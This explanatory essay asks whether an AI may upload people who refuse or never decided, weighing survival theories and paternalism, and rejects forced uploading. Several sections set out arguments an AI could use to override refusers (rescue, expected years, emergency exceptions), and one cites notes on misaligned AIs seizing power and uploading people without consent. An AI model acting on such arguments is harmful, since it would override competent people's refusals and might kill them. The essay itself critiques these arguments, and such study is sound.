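# Consent to mind uploading: may an AI upload people who refuse, or who never decided?

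## What is uploading, and why do people disagree about whether it is survival?

Mind uploading is a hypothetical procedure in which a machine scans a brain in enough detail to simulate it in software, on the hypothesis that the simulation would run the mind too. An "upload" is the resulting software mind, whether or not it is the original person. Philosophers have mostly treated uploading as a choice people make for themselves, often when they are dying. An AI able to upload other people raises the further question of what it may do to those who refuse and those who never formed a view. This question is hard largely because people disagree about whether the person scanned survives.

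Suppose an AI can upload everyone in a small town. The scan destroys the brain, and the uploads wake in a simulated version of the town. Ana believes she would survive and wants to be uploaded. Ben has read the same material and understands it as well as she does, but he believes the machine would kill him and start up a copy with his memories. He is a refuser, meaning a competent adult who has been told about uploading and declines it. Chloe has never thought about uploading. She is a silent person, meaning someone who has expressed no view, whether because they cannot, because nobody asked or because they are undecided. All three are in good health. Suppose also that the technology works and that life as an upload is pleasant, so Ana and Ben disagree only about whether they would survive.

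Uploading requires an emulation of a person's brain, not just a simulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines a simulation as something that matches a brain's outputs by any means that works, and an emulation as something that matches them by running the same internal causal processes at some chosen level of detail. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make up a memory. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

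### Three kinds of uploading

The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes three ways to upload a mind. In destructive uploading, a technician freezes the brain, records its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and loads the record into a computer model. In gradual replacement, tiny devices enter the living brain. Each attaches itself to a neuron, learns to reproduce that neuron's behaviour, takes its place and moves on to another, until no biological neurons remain. The third way copies the brain and leaves it intact. That would need a non-invasive scanner able to record individual neurons and synapses, and Chalmers did not expect one soon. From here on, "uploading" on its own means destructive uploading.

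It is also the kind closest to existing laboratory methods. To map a brain's wiring, researchers fix the dead tissue chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each one, usually with an electron microscope. Zanichelli and colleagues report complete maps only for small animals such as the fruit fly. In humans, they report a map of about one cubic millimetre of cortex. The startup Eon Systems announced an "uploaded" fly in March 2026, but its model takes only the wiring and the number of contacts from a real fly, and the model's makers predicted or assumed the rest, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука. Emulating a human brain is probably a few decades off, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026).

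How much Ben's consent matters depends partly on which procedure the AI uses. If it copies his brain and leaves the original intact, he survives on any view, though he may have a serious complaint about the copy. Weber's *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* cites an estimate that gradual replacement would take around 1,000 days at a rate of 1,000 neurons per second. For much of that time, Ben could stop the process with most of his own brain still in place. He would have no such chance with a destructive scan, which nobody can reverse. If Ben was right that he wouldn't survive it, the AI would have killed a healthy man, and the person best placed to object would no longer exist. One can find this alarming without thinking Ben is probably right. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive, but says he would still hesitate before undergoing the destructive procedure.

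### Whether the upload is conscious, and whether it is the same person

Chalmers splits "Will I survive?" into two questions. One is whether the upload has any experiences at all. Biological theorists of consciousness hold that only living tissue can have experiences, while functionalists hold that the right causal organisation is enough, whatever the material. If the biological theorists are right, Ana and Ben both lose everything, because their uploads are active in the simulated town but experience nothing.

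Chalmers argues for the functionalist answer by imagining that a person's neurons are replaced one by one with devices that have exactly the same inputs and outputs. The person's behaviour never changes, but their consciousness must either vanish suddenly, fade, or stay. If it vanished suddenly, their whole inner life would depend on a single neuron or part of one. If it faded, someone partway through might see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that colours looked the same as ever. Chalmers finds both less plausible than consciousness staying throughout, in which case the finished upload is conscious. The argument assumes that a computer can reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does. It also depends on which outcome seems least implausible, and someone already convinced that silicon cannot feel may think that is fading.

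Even if the argument succeeds, it does not answer the second question. Chalmers imagines a molecule-for-molecule twin who has the same kind of conscious states as he does. If somebody kills Chalmers, he is dead even though his twin is alive and well. Two beings can therefore share an organisation and a kind of experience without being the same being. Ben can grant that his upload would be conscious, cheerful and exactly like him, but he doubts that it would be him. If he is right, the AI will have killed one person and created another, who presumably has claims of his own.

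### The main views of survival

On psychological theories, a person continues wherever there is the right sort of continuity in memories, intentions and character traits, with earlier mental states causing later ones. People who side with Ana usually have this view in mind, but only one version of it supports her. Weber distinguishes a wide view, on which any causal route from the old mental states to the new will do, from a narrow view, on which the route must run through the same continuing mental hardware, in practice the brain. A scan followed by a computer model satisfies the wide view, so Ana survives, and so does Ben, despite his fears. On the narrow view, both die. Accepting a psychological theory therefore doesn't automatically mean accepting that people survive uploading, and Weber thinks the narrow view has the better claim to be called the standard one.

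Biological theories start from the fact that human beings are animals. An animal lasts as long as its life processes do, and a program running in a data centre does not continue Ben's. On this view, Ben is right, and the procedure kills Ana too, even though she wants it. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Would You Survive Brain Twinning?* reaches the same conclusion about C, a patient who moves his consciousness to an artificial substrate before his illness kills him. If C is a human organism, he is dead. Another thought experiment counts against the theory. If surgeons removed and destroyed everything except a person's brain, and kept the brain working normally, most people would say that the person was still there, although very little of the animal would be. Some biological theorists reply that the animal itself survives as long as its brain does. That answers the objection but does not help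 Ana, since the scan destroys her brain.

Another view is that survival depends on some further fact beyond the continuity of body or mind, traditionally the soul. Ana would survive if her soul followed the pattern of her mind into new hardware but not if it left when her body died, and no scan could show which had happened. A similar view is possible without souls. In *Should You Upload Your Mind?* (2023), Gäb says that he cares about a "minimal self", the first-person standpoint that makes an experience his. He imagines linking two brains so that one mirrors the other. Both people see the same flower in the same way, yet each has his own experience of it. Gäb concludes that neither a particular brain nor a particular set of memories determines whose experience it is, and that nobody knows what does. If he is right, Ana and Ben are both too confident. Gäb would probably still accept the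 upload, but his imagined customer is terminally ill and has nothing to lose. Ben is healthy and may have forty years left, so he has no reason to take the same gamble.

Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped most of this debate, held that identity is not what matters. His central case, as Chalmers presents it, is fission. Suppose that the two halves of one brain go on working in two different bodies. The original person cannot be identical to both of the resulting people, because they would then have to be identical to each other. Yet each of them stands to the original in the relation that ordinary survival involves, which Parfit called relation R, and it would be odd to treat a double success as a death. What one should care about, he concluded, is that relation. The Uehiro Oxford Institute applies the same reasoning to C. It finds the question whether he survived ambiguous,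 much as it is ambiguous whether an early embryo survives when it splits into twins, but on some views it can still say that what mattered to C persists. Ana, on this view, gets what she should want from uploading even if the upload is not strictly her. Ben may be correct that it would not be him and still be wrong to mind so much. But Ben does mind, and an AI that relied on Parfit to overrule him would be correcting his values as well as his metaphysics. (There are also views on which a person's own attitudes help to fix whether he survives, so that Ana and Ben might both be right.)

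### Two arguments that pull in opposite directions

Chalmers sets out one argument for each side and thinks both are strong. The first favours Ben. Suppose a machine scans Dave without harming him, leaving two conscious beings, BioDave in the chair and DigiDave in the computer. It seems plain that BioDave, who keeps the house and the friends, is Dave, and that DigiDave is somebody new. But the computer has done exactly what it would have done if the scan had destroyed the brain. If DigiDave is not Dave when the original lives, it is hard to see how killing the original could make DigiDave Dave.

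Defenders of uploading have two main replies. A closest-continuer theory says that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to him, so DigiDave is Dave provided that BioDave is gone. A drawback is that Dave's survival then depends on what happens to somebody else. The second reply, which Chalmers prefers, treats the copying as fission in Parfit's sense: Dave survives as both BioDave and DigiDave, though he is identical to neither.

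In the argument for Ana's side, devices replace one per cent of Dave's brain each month for a hundred months. Dave(n) is the person after n months. Nobody dies from losing one per cent of their brain if a device takes over its function at once, so Dave(n+1) is the same person as Dave(n) at every step. It follows that Dave(100), who has no biological neurons left, is Dave. The same process could take hours, minutes or seconds. If there is no particular speed at which it becomes fatal, replacing everything at once should be survivable too. Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best answer is that a person survives gradual replacement because of the intermediate stages, which an instant replacement lacks.

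Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that if a person survives gradual replacement, they also survive a destructive scan, and if they don't survive one, they don't survive the other. They compare a destructive scan with a procedure that replaces every neuron with an artificial one at the same instant, and stipulate that both end in the same physical object. The main remaining difference is the distance between the new hardware and the old, and no distance seems a plausible boundary between life and death. Instant replacement differs from gradual replacement only in speed.

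Weber disputes the step about speed. A car that gets new parts over the years is still the same car, but if a garage throws away every part at once and assembles the same model from new ones, the owner has a new car. He argues that this is because a lasting object's earlier states cause its later ones from within, and new parts contribute to that process only once the object has had time to incorporate them. In his toy model, an object has 100 parts, and a new part counts as old after three units of time. If one part is replaced per unit, 97 of the 100 parts are old after ten units. If ten are replaced per unit, only 70 are old. If all 100 are replaced at once, no old parts remain to continue the object.

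Weber claims only that it is reasonable to prefer the gradual procedure, and the argument supports about that much. It assumes that people persist in roughly the way that cars and trees do, which a wide psychological theorist will reject. Still, it bears on what the AI should offer, because some people who would refuse a destructive scan might accept gradual replacement, which Chalmers too calls the safest form of uploading. Ben might refuse both if he thinks that silicon cannot be conscious, since he would then see gradual replacement as a slow death.

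### Why a perfect upload would not settle it

Uploading volunteers and asking them whether they survived would not settle the disagreement. Suppose that the AI uploads Ana, who is willing, and the result is flawless. It has her memories and her laugh, and it reports that the process was painless and that she is delighted to be there. This gives Ben no reason to change his mind because, as Gäb observes, an uploaded mind will certainly say and feel that it is the original, whether or not it is.

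Evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more likely on one than on the other. A perfect upload will say, with the same sincerity, that Ana survived, whether she did or she died and a perfect copy took her place. Its testimony therefore leaves the odds unchanged. An upload with missing memories or a changed temper would be evidence against the procedure, so a good upload does remove the worry that the machine might make mistakes. But Ben's argument never depended on that worry. According to the position that Wiley and Koene set out to refute, the original person does not survive even when the procedure works perfectly.

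Ana can't find out by trying it, either. If she survives, she will experience waking up, but an upload who was not Ana would have an experience just like it, and would also remember having been confident beforehand. If she does not survive, she will not be there to notice. Chalmers expects that once gradual uploading became common, most people would come to believe that it was survival, and the contrary belief would seem "faintly ridiculous". He may well be right about what people would believe, but friends and relatives would become convinced in the same way even if the procedure killed everyone who underwent it.

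More neuroscience would not settle their disagreement either, since Ana and Ben can agree about every neuron and still disagree about whether uploading is survival. Philosophers have known the arguments for longer and remain divided when surveyed. A very capable AI might produce a better argument than any of theirs, and Ben should listen to it, but the AI could not settle the question by showing him an upload.

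## May an AI upload an adult who refuses?

Almost nobody argues that an AI should upload people by force. When a critic of uploading complained in an online discussion that some enthusiasts wanted to upload everyone, willing or not, a commenter replied that none of the people the critic had linked to held that view, and called it "pretty crazy". But there is a serious argument for overriding a refuser like Ben, and it starts from premises most people accept. Ben wants to go on living. If uploading is survival, he will lose hundreds of years of life by refusing it, because of a philosophical mistake. And people generally think a rescuer may use some force to stop a man from dying by mistake.

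### The argument from rescue

In *Killed by bad philosophy*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth (2010) tells a story that makes refusal look tragic. A man has an aneurysm deep in his brain that is about to burst. A surgeon offers to cool his brain to 10°C and stop his heart for an hour, long enough to clip the aneurysm. All communication between his neurons would cease. The man has read that the self emerges from the brain's ongoing activity, concludes that nobody could survive an hour without it, and refuses. A week later the aneurysm kills him. Years afterwards, his son hears that other patients are living normal lives after the operation, and says that bad philosophy killed his father. In reality, surgeons have used this operation since the late 1950s. Hayworth expects people a century from now to say that bad philosophy also killed those who refused uploading.

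Hayworth thinks people mistakenly assume that something uniquely theirs is present in every moment of their experience, and so fear that a scan would lose it. In his view, very little in a single moment is unique to anybody. A hiker alone in the woods could have a stroke that destroyed his ability to understand speech, and notice nothing until someone spoke to him. Hayworth thinks people are distinguished by a vast store of memories, skills and habits, most of it inactive at any given time, and that a scan could copy it. He considers the feeling of being a unique self right now an illusion, like the impression of seeing one's whole visual field in sharp detail.

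An AI that accepted all this might see Ben as being like the man with the aneurysm. Hayworth says the only unrealistic part of that story is that the doctor lets his patient "commit suicide over such a flimsy philosophical argument". The AI could add that it shares Ben's goal, which is for Ben to live, and that he is wrong only about how to achieve it.

Hayworth does not conclude that anyone should force Ben. The doctor he considers realistic would try to persuade Ben by pointing to the hundreds of patients who had recovered. Hayworth also writes that science supplies facts, not values, and that each person must decide what to regard as their "true self". At the end of the essay, he demands the right to be uploaded himself.

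His comparison has a weakness too. A patient who wakes from the operation has the same brain and body as before, so nearly everyone, whatever their theory, would agree that he survived. His recovery is evidence against the theory that made the man in the story refuse, but cheerful uploads, however many, would not be evidence against Ben's view. Hayworth's account of the self is also aimed at people who identify with their stream of experience. Ben may think that he is a living animal, in which case the hiker's stroke has no bearing on his reasons. The cases also differ because the man with the aneurysm had a week to live, while Ben is healthy.

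### Soft and hard paternalism

Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1971), defines paternalism roughly as interfering with a person's liberty solely for that person's good. His examples include laws that make motorcyclists wear helmets and court orders that impose blood transfusions on members of certain religious groups. Soft paternalists accept such interference only when the choice is uninformed, involuntary or incompetent. Hard paternalists sometimes accept it even when the person understands the choice and makes it freely.

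The standard example comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to step onto a bridge that an official knows is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill says the official may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one desires, and the man does not desire to fall into the river. But if the bridge is merely risky, then unless the man is a child, delirious or too agitated to think, the official may only warn him, because only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts the case to a man who speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back because nobody can tell him that the bridge is damaged.

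The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg turned this into a rule, which Richard Arneson quotes in *Mill versus Paternalism* (1980). Under this rule, the state may stop people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or temporarily, while it finds out whether they are acting voluntarily.

Ben's refusal passes these tests. He has read what Ana has read, he is competent, and nobody has pressured him. If the AI doubted any of this, soft paternalism would let it ask him more questions, but not scan him. Mill's official stops the man only until he has heard that the bridge is unsafe, and then the man can decide for himself. A destructive scan is permanent, so it cannot be a temporary measure while the AI finds out what Ben really wants. There is also no rush to warn him, since he has perhaps forty years in which to hear better arguments and change his mind.

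### Is a disputed belief a kind of misinformation?

The AI might reply that Ben is uninformed after all. If people survive uploading, then Ben is wrong about what refusing will do to him, just as the walker is wrong about the bridge, and he doesn't want to die any more than the walker wants to fall.

Some mistakes would fit this description. Suppose Ben refused because he had heard that uploads were in constant pain, or that the AI switched them off after a year. Both claims are false in the imagined town, and the AI ought to correct them before it treats his answer as final. But it would correct them by telling him the truth and showing him evidence he could check. Once he knew the facts, his decision would be informed, whichever way it went.

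Ben's belief that he would not survive can't be checked in the way that the danger of Mill's bridge can. Someone has ascertained that the bridge is unsafe, and the walker can confirm it by looking at the rotten planks. Ben and the AI have no test of survival that they both accept. People who have studied personal identity for decades hold incompatible theories of it, so many of them must be wrong. If a wrong theory made a choice uninformed, a large share of these experts would be unfit to decide about their own survival.

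An AI that treated such beliefs as ignorance would also presumably override religious people most often. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* found that people who believed in no afterlife approved of mind uploading more than people who were certain that there was one. The same principle would let an AI that held a biological theory of survival stop Ana from uploading, because it would believe that she was about to kill herself without realising it.

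It can be reasonable to drag a man out of a burning house because of a false belief, yet unreasonable to scan Ben because of a disputed one. A defender of force might compare Ben to a man who refuses to leave the house because he believes that fire cannot hurt him. Most people would drag the man out, however calmly he explained his reasons. But if he turned out to be right, he would have lost only a few minutes and some dignity, whereas Ben will have lost his life if he turns out to be right. The man is also still alive afterwards by everyone's standards, including his own.

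Suppose the AI had discovered the truth about survival. If Ben could follow its reasoning, the AI could explain it to him, and force would be unnecessary. If he couldn't follow it, or followed it but wasn't convinced, he would be like a competent patient who rejects his doctor's advice. Calling him uninformed would then mean only that he disagreed with the AI, and soft paternalism would allow everything that hard paternalism does.

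### What hard paternalism would have to show

So uploading Ben could only be justified by hard paternalism. The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope notes that more philosophers have endorsed hard paternalism than one might expect, but that far fewer have defended it carefully. Still, there are reasonable objections to banning it altogether. Grill (2010) argues in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons* that Feinberg's position prevents a person's own good from counting at all as a reason for limiting their liberty, rather than just ranking liberty above it. Grill considers this unreasonable, partly because it would sometimes require bystanders to let people severely harm themselves without intending to.

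One can agree with Grill that Ben's good counts as a reason to upload him and still oppose doing so, because the AI must also show that this reason outweighs his refusal. The usual examples of acceptable hard paternalism are much easier to defend than uploading Ben. A motorcyclist who has to wear a helmet can take it off when he gets home. He already values an intact skull, as Dworkin observes, and nobody seriously disputes that helmets protect skulls. Uploading is irreversible, and Ben disputes its supposed benefit.

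Dworkin finds two arguments in Mill. One is that people usually know their own interests better than anyone else does, so interference usually goes wrong. This argument supports only a presumption against paternalism, and a very capable AI would weaken that presumption. An AI that had observed Ben for years might predict better than he could which job or marriage would make him happy. But knowing his feelings and circumstances would not tell the AI whether he would survive a scan.

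Mill's other argument is that choosing how to live is valuable in itself, even when the choice is foolish. An AI's superior intelligence doesn't weaken this argument. If an AI overruled Ben on the ground that it knew better, it would deny him the right to run his own life, which Mill thought every mature person should have.

Dworkin does allow some paternalism. Rational people know they are sometimes weak or ignorant, so they might agree in advance to let others restrain them, as Odysseus did when he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas. Dworkin compares such agreements to "social insurance policies", and thinks they could cover goods such as health, which people need whatever else they want. Survival looks like a good of this kind. But Odysseus gave the order himself, whereas Ben would not agree in advance to let an AI scan him whenever it thinks he is wrong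 about survival, because he thinks he would die as a result.

Mill holds that the law should not enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery, because the seller would use his freedom once to give up all of it. Ben's refusal gives up very little at any one time, since he can change his mind tomorrow, or in 2050. The scan would take the decision out of his hands for good. So Mill's argument doesn't support uploading him, though the AI might also cite it and say that Ben is giving up a thousand years of choices.

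### The expected-years argument

The AI could try to avoid the metaphysics by treating uploading as a gamble. Suppose Ben has 40 years left in his body, and uploading would give him 1,000 years if he survives the scan and none if he doesn't. If he survives with probability *p*, uploading gives him an average of 1,000*p* years, which is more than 40 when *p* is greater than 4 per cent.

An AI that maximised Ben's expected years would therefore upload him by force even if it were almost 96 per cent sure that this would kill him. The chance of survival it required would fall to 0.4 per cent if uploads lived for 10,000 years, and to 0.004 per cent if they lived for a million.

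The gamble looks worse when there are many refusers. If a surgeon performs an operation with a 5 per cent success rate on a million people, about 50,000 of them live. But on most theories, if uploading kills one person, it kills everyone who is uploaded. At a *p* of 5 per cent, uploading a million people like Ben yields 50 million expected years of life, against 40 million if the AI leaves them alone. To gain the extra 10 million, the AI would have to accept a 95 per cent chance of killing all million people.

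The calculation also gives every extra year of life equal value. If the value of a life grew only with the square root of its length, 1,000 years would be worth five times as much as 40, instead of twenty-five times, and the threshold would rise to 20 per cent. That threshold would still permit an AI to scan Ben when it was nearly 80 per cent sure that he would die.

More importantly, the calculation assumes that Ben must be uploaded now or never. If he waits until his body is failing and then takes the gamble, he gets his 40 years plus an average of 1,000*p* more. He might die first in an accident that destroys his brain, but if *p* is 50 per cent, uploading him today gives him more expected years only if his chance of losing the later opportunity is above roughly 8 per cent. An AI that cared about his lifespan could reduce that chance by protecting him from accidents, and ask him again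 when he is eighty.

Ana could still sensibly take the gamble at 10 per cent if she cared a great deal about seeing the distant future. She would be risking her own forty years, and it is up to her how much she minds dying early. But if the AI uploaded Ben, it would be risking his years. If the upload failed, he would bear the whole loss, though he never agreed to the bet and may have put the odds much lower. If he thinks *p* is 1 per cent, then by the same arithmetic he would be trading 40 years for 10. Similarly, a surgeon might offer a willing patient an operation that kills nineteen people in twenty and gives the twentieth a thousand years, but the size of the prize would not excuse forcing it on a healthy man.

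Part of the objection remains even if the odds are good. Suppose the AI was 99.9 per cent sure that Ben would survive. The risk would be similar to that of some routine surgery, and the expected gain would be enormous. But surgeons may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even when the surgery is routine and they are confident that it would save his life. A high *p* makes it more urgent to persuade Ben, and makes his refusal sadder if he is wrong, but it doesn't permit the AI to upload him against his will.

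An AI adding up years for Ben's sake should also count only the years Ben himself would live. If Ben dies in the scan, his upload may still enjoy a thousand happy years, but those would be someone else's. If the AI included them in the total, uploading would come out ahead even if *p* were zero, since 1,000 is more than 40. An AI that killed Ben so that someone else could live those years would not be acting for his good, so its reason would not be paternalistic.

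### Agar's wager against uploading

The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, reaches the opposite conclusion through a wager between two views. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects uploaded minds to think and to become vastly more intelligent. The philosopher John Searle holds that computers manipulate symbols without understanding them, in which case nobody would be conscious in the machine. Someone who uploads gains enhancements if Kurzweil is right but dies if Searle is, while someone who declines stays alive either way and risks only missing the enhancements. Agar thinks that even a person who is 80 per cent confident in Kurzweil should decline.

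He reaches this result partly by valuing the prize differently. He says most people would prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, even though both are worth $100,000 on average, because the first million buys most of what they want. He also expects medicine to reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which new treatments add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy each year, before anyone can upload a human, so a healthy person would have a very long life to lose.

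That second point greatly weakens the expected-years argument. If medicine could give Ben 500 biological years, the threshold for uploading him would rise from 4 per cent to 50. If it could give him 1,000, uploading would have to be perfectly safe just to match it. An AI that could scan and emulate a whole human brain might well be able to slow ageing too, and Ben would probably welcome that help. Agar makes an exception for the terminally ill, who may have little to lose by uploading.

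Neil Levy (2011), in *Searle's Wager*, replies that Agar's principle would forbid too much. Agar had written that the wager requires only a nonzero chance that Searle is right. But crossing the road carries some chance of death, and so do the brain implants Agar approves of, as the emerging-technologies think tank IEET points out in its account of the dispute. Levy also thinks uploading is less likely to be fatal than Agar supposes.

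According to the philosopher John Danaher's post *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014), Agar conceded that the size of the risk matters, but argued that it is large enough because a modest person takes seriously the possibility that equally well-informed opponents are right. Agar imagines an omniscient being who offers a small sum of money if one's philosophical commitments are true, and death if they are false. Agar is fairly sure that everything is physical, but would not bet his life on it. Danaher objects that this only restates the original wager in more general terms. That seems right, although the example does show how differently people treat a belief when they argue for it and when their lives depend on it.

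Both wagers face a more basic objection. In a forum discussion of Agar's paper, also headed *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, one commenter called it "fundamentally confused" to assign a probability to whether one will "really go on". Someone who agrees with Parfit that identity is not what matters might say the same. If they are right, there is no *p* to put into the calculation, and the AI cannot use the calculation to justify overriding Ben.

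Agar's wager seems sound advice for healthy people who can expect long biological lives, and weaker advice for everyone else. But an adult may make an unwise bet with her own life, so the AI may not use the wager to stop Ana from uploading, or the expected-years argument to force Ben to upload.

### Does an emergency cancel a refusal?

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt published notes on how many people would die if misaligned AIs, meaning AIs that act against their developers' intentions, seized power. He guessed about half of those alive. He counted uploading people without their consent as death, unless they would be fine with it on reflection. Whether that exception is justified depends on how much such approval should matter. His classification does not settle whether an upload is the original person, but under it an AI that uploaded all the refusers could not claim to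 have spared everyone.

In the discussion under the notes, another participant doubted that a slightly kind AI would bother to keep humans in their bodies. Greenblatt thought it might. He said a fairly natural rule for such an AI would be not to upload people without their consent when they regard uploading as death, "unless there are no better options". The rule protects Ben in ordinary circumstances, but its exception could allow the AI to upload him despite his refusal.

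Suppose Ben is in a building that will collapse in ten minutes, and nobody can get him out. The AI can scan him through the wall. It explains this, and he refuses. The expected-years argument is strongest here, since he has almost no biological years to lose and any chance of survival is an improvement. If the AI scans him and he was right that he wouldn't survive it, the AI will have shortened his life by ten minutes, which is much less serious than killing a healthy man with forty years ahead of him.

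Even so, Ben's refusal remains valid in an emergency. Doctors may give emergency treatment without consent when a patient cannot answer and they do not know his wishes. They may not override a competent patient who refuses, which is why an adult Jehovah's Witness can generally turn down blood even when he will die without it. Ben has also refused, and his reasons may not depend on how long he has left. He may not want somebody else to wake up with his memories and a claim on his wife, or he may think that his soul is about to go somewhere better. The AI should make the offer clearly and keep it open until the last moment, but it should let him refuse.

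"No better options" also needs a standard for comparing the options. If the AI uses its own theory of survival, it will rank forced uploading above any natural death. Since everyone dies eventually, the exception would then come to cover everyone who refuses. The rule can protect refusers only if Ben's preference for an option helps make it better for him. By that standard, being left to die may be better for him than being uploaded.

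A powerful AI would usually have other ways to keep people alive. Greenblatt estimated that keeping humans physically alive would delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a year, and probably by less than a month, and would use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Even if the AI wanted to boil the oceans, it could build shelters first. If it boiled them without building shelters and then announced that uploading was the only way to save people, it would have created the emergency itself and could hardly cite it as a reason to ignore their refusals.

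One participant came close to defending forced uploading, though of aliens. He suggested that humans might care about the aliens' preferences and still upload them "due to the sheer benefits", since computers could run far more minds than a planet can hold. This argument from efficiency would apply equally if uploading were certain to kill them.

### New Jersey's religious exemption

If the AI refrains from scanning Ben because he regards scanning as death, it lets Ben's view of death govern how it treats him. This has a legal precedent. In every American state, doctors may declare a patient dead when the whole brain has irreversibly stopped functioning, even if a ventilator keeps the heart beating. Some people, including many Orthodox Jews, believe that a person whose heart is still beating is alive. The New Jersey Declaration of Death Act of 1991 accommodates them. If a doctor has reason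 to believe that declaring a patient brain-dead would violate the patient's personal religious beliefs, the doctor must wait until circulation and breathing have irreversibly stopped. The doctor can learn of those beliefs from medical records, relatives or anyone else who knows the patient's religious views. Health insurers may not deny coverage because of those beliefs.

The best-known case is that of Jahi McMath, a thirteen-year-old girl who bled heavily after throat surgery in Oakland, California, in December 2013. Her heart stopped, and doctors declared her brain-dead a few days later. Her Christian family did not accept that she was dead. After a court battle, they took her to New Jersey in January 2014, where doctors kept her on a ventilator. California had already issued a death certificate, but New Jersey did not issue one until her heart stopped in June 2018, so she was legally dead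 in one state and alive in the other for more than four years. The neurologist Alan Shewmon came to believe that she had regained some responsiveness and no longer met the criteria for brain death, but other specialists disputed this.

Critics find it absurd that a legally dead person can become legally alive again by crossing a state line. They also object that intensive care is expensive and that a patient who will never recover may occupy a bed that others need. Another objection is that the exemption is too narrow, because it covers religious beliefs but not secular ones, and a person can reject brain death on philosophical grounds. The bioethicist Robert Veatch argued for many years that people should be able to choose among several reasonable definitions of death for themselves, whether or not their reasons were religious. McMath's case raises a further problem, because the statute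 refers to the patient's own beliefs, and a thirteen-year-old's beliefs are hard to separate from her mother's.

The exemption was still in force in 2025, and no other state had gone as far. New York, for example, requires hospitals to make reasonable accommodation for objections to brain death but lets them decide what is reasonable. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, considered whether to allow for objections while revising its definition of death, but suspended the work in 2023 when its members could not agree.

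The New Jersey law would not help Ben, because his objection is philosophical rather than religious, but the reason for the law applies to him too. Legislators only had to recognise that reasonable people disagreed about death and that treating a living person as dead would be a terrible mistake. They did not have to decide whether Orthodox Jews were right. Respecting Ben's view would also require less of other people, since he only needs the AI to leave him alone, while McMath's family needed a ventilator, nurses and an insurer to pay for them.

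## Does a person's own view decide whether they survive?

New Jersey's legislators let a patient's beliefs about death govern how doctors treat him, but they did not think his beliefs keep him alive. Some philosophers go further and argue that what a person cares about, or how his community treats him, helps determine whether he survives. If they are right, Ana and Ben can disagree about uploading and each be right about their own case.

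### How caring could settle survival

Conventionalists about personal identity think Ben won't be there for the upload's first morning partly because he doesn't look forward to it in the way people look forward to their own futures. Most people would say instead that he doesn't look forward to it because he won't be there. Miller (2009), in *Deciphering Person-identity Conventionalism*, puts the conventionalist idea as "I am what I care about".

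Braddon-Mitchell and Miller (2004), in *How to be a Conventional Person*, compare persons with nations. A nation consists of land, people and shared practices, and without the practices there would be only a territory with people living on it. Similarly, they think, a person consists of a conscious being and certain practices, such as anticipating future experiences, planning for them and taking responsibility for past actions. On their view, a human being who did not care about any future would be conscious but not a person.

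Normally nobody notices these practices, because a person's body and mind nearly always continue together. Destructive uploading separates them by continuing Ana's memories and character without her body. Ordinary practice does not settle whether that is enough for her to survive. Conventionalists think the question is settled by what people come to care about, and that there is no hidden fact to discover.

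The philosopher Trenton Merricks objects that nobody fears "death by paradigm shift". Braddon-Mitchell and Miller reply that the practices that matter most are the person's own. If a law declared that people with brown hair were not persons, they would still make plans and hope for things, so they would still be persons. For the same reason, an AI could not make uploading count as survival for Ben by announcing a new policy. Ben could not easily change his own attitude either, since much of it may be a product of evolution.

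The version that best fits Ana and Ben is in Braddon-Mitchell and Miller's *Conativism about Personal Identity*. A person today can be connected to later beings in several ways, such as by having the same living body or a continuous mind. On this view, survival for each person is whichever of these connections she cares about in a first-personal way, chiefly by anticipating the later being's experiences. In the paper's example, Martha and Phyllida consider a teletransporter, a machine that preserves the mind but not the body. They agree on every fact about the machine, and neither believes in souls. Martha would survive because she cares about the continuity of her mind, while Phyllida would not because she cares about the continuity of her body, and neither is mistaken. The philosopher Matti Eklund calls views of this kind "self-concern relativism".

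Mark Johnston, who first presented a view of this kind in 1989, later extended it well beyond machines. In *Surviving Death, Again* (2024), Johnston recalls that in *Surviving Death* (2010) he held that a person's deepest attitudes toward the future determine which future bodies will be his. According to a notice in the Princeton Alumni Weekly, Johnston argued that a truly good person, who cares about other people's lives and finds his own end comparatively unimportant, survives death by living on in the people who come after him. Johnston has since changed his mind about what survival requires.

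### One procedure with two outcomes

Suppose the AI scans Ana and Ben with the same machine and equal precision, destroying each body and preserving each mind. Ana anticipates the upload's experiences as her own, so for her, survival is continuity of mind. She survives because the upload has that continuity with her. Ben anticipates only the experiences of the living body he has now, so he dies when the scan ends that body's life. The outcomes differ because Ana and Ben cared about different things before the scan, not because of any difference between the scans themselves.

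Consent usually makes an act permissible without changing its physical result; a surgeon's incision is just as deep if the patient never agreed to it. But if conventionalists are right, the attitude behind Ana's consent is also part of what makes the result count as survival. Ben is then right that he would die, which undermines the argument from rescue. The AI also cannot use one probability of survival for everybody, because even if it somehow knew that Ana had survived, it could not infer that Ben would.

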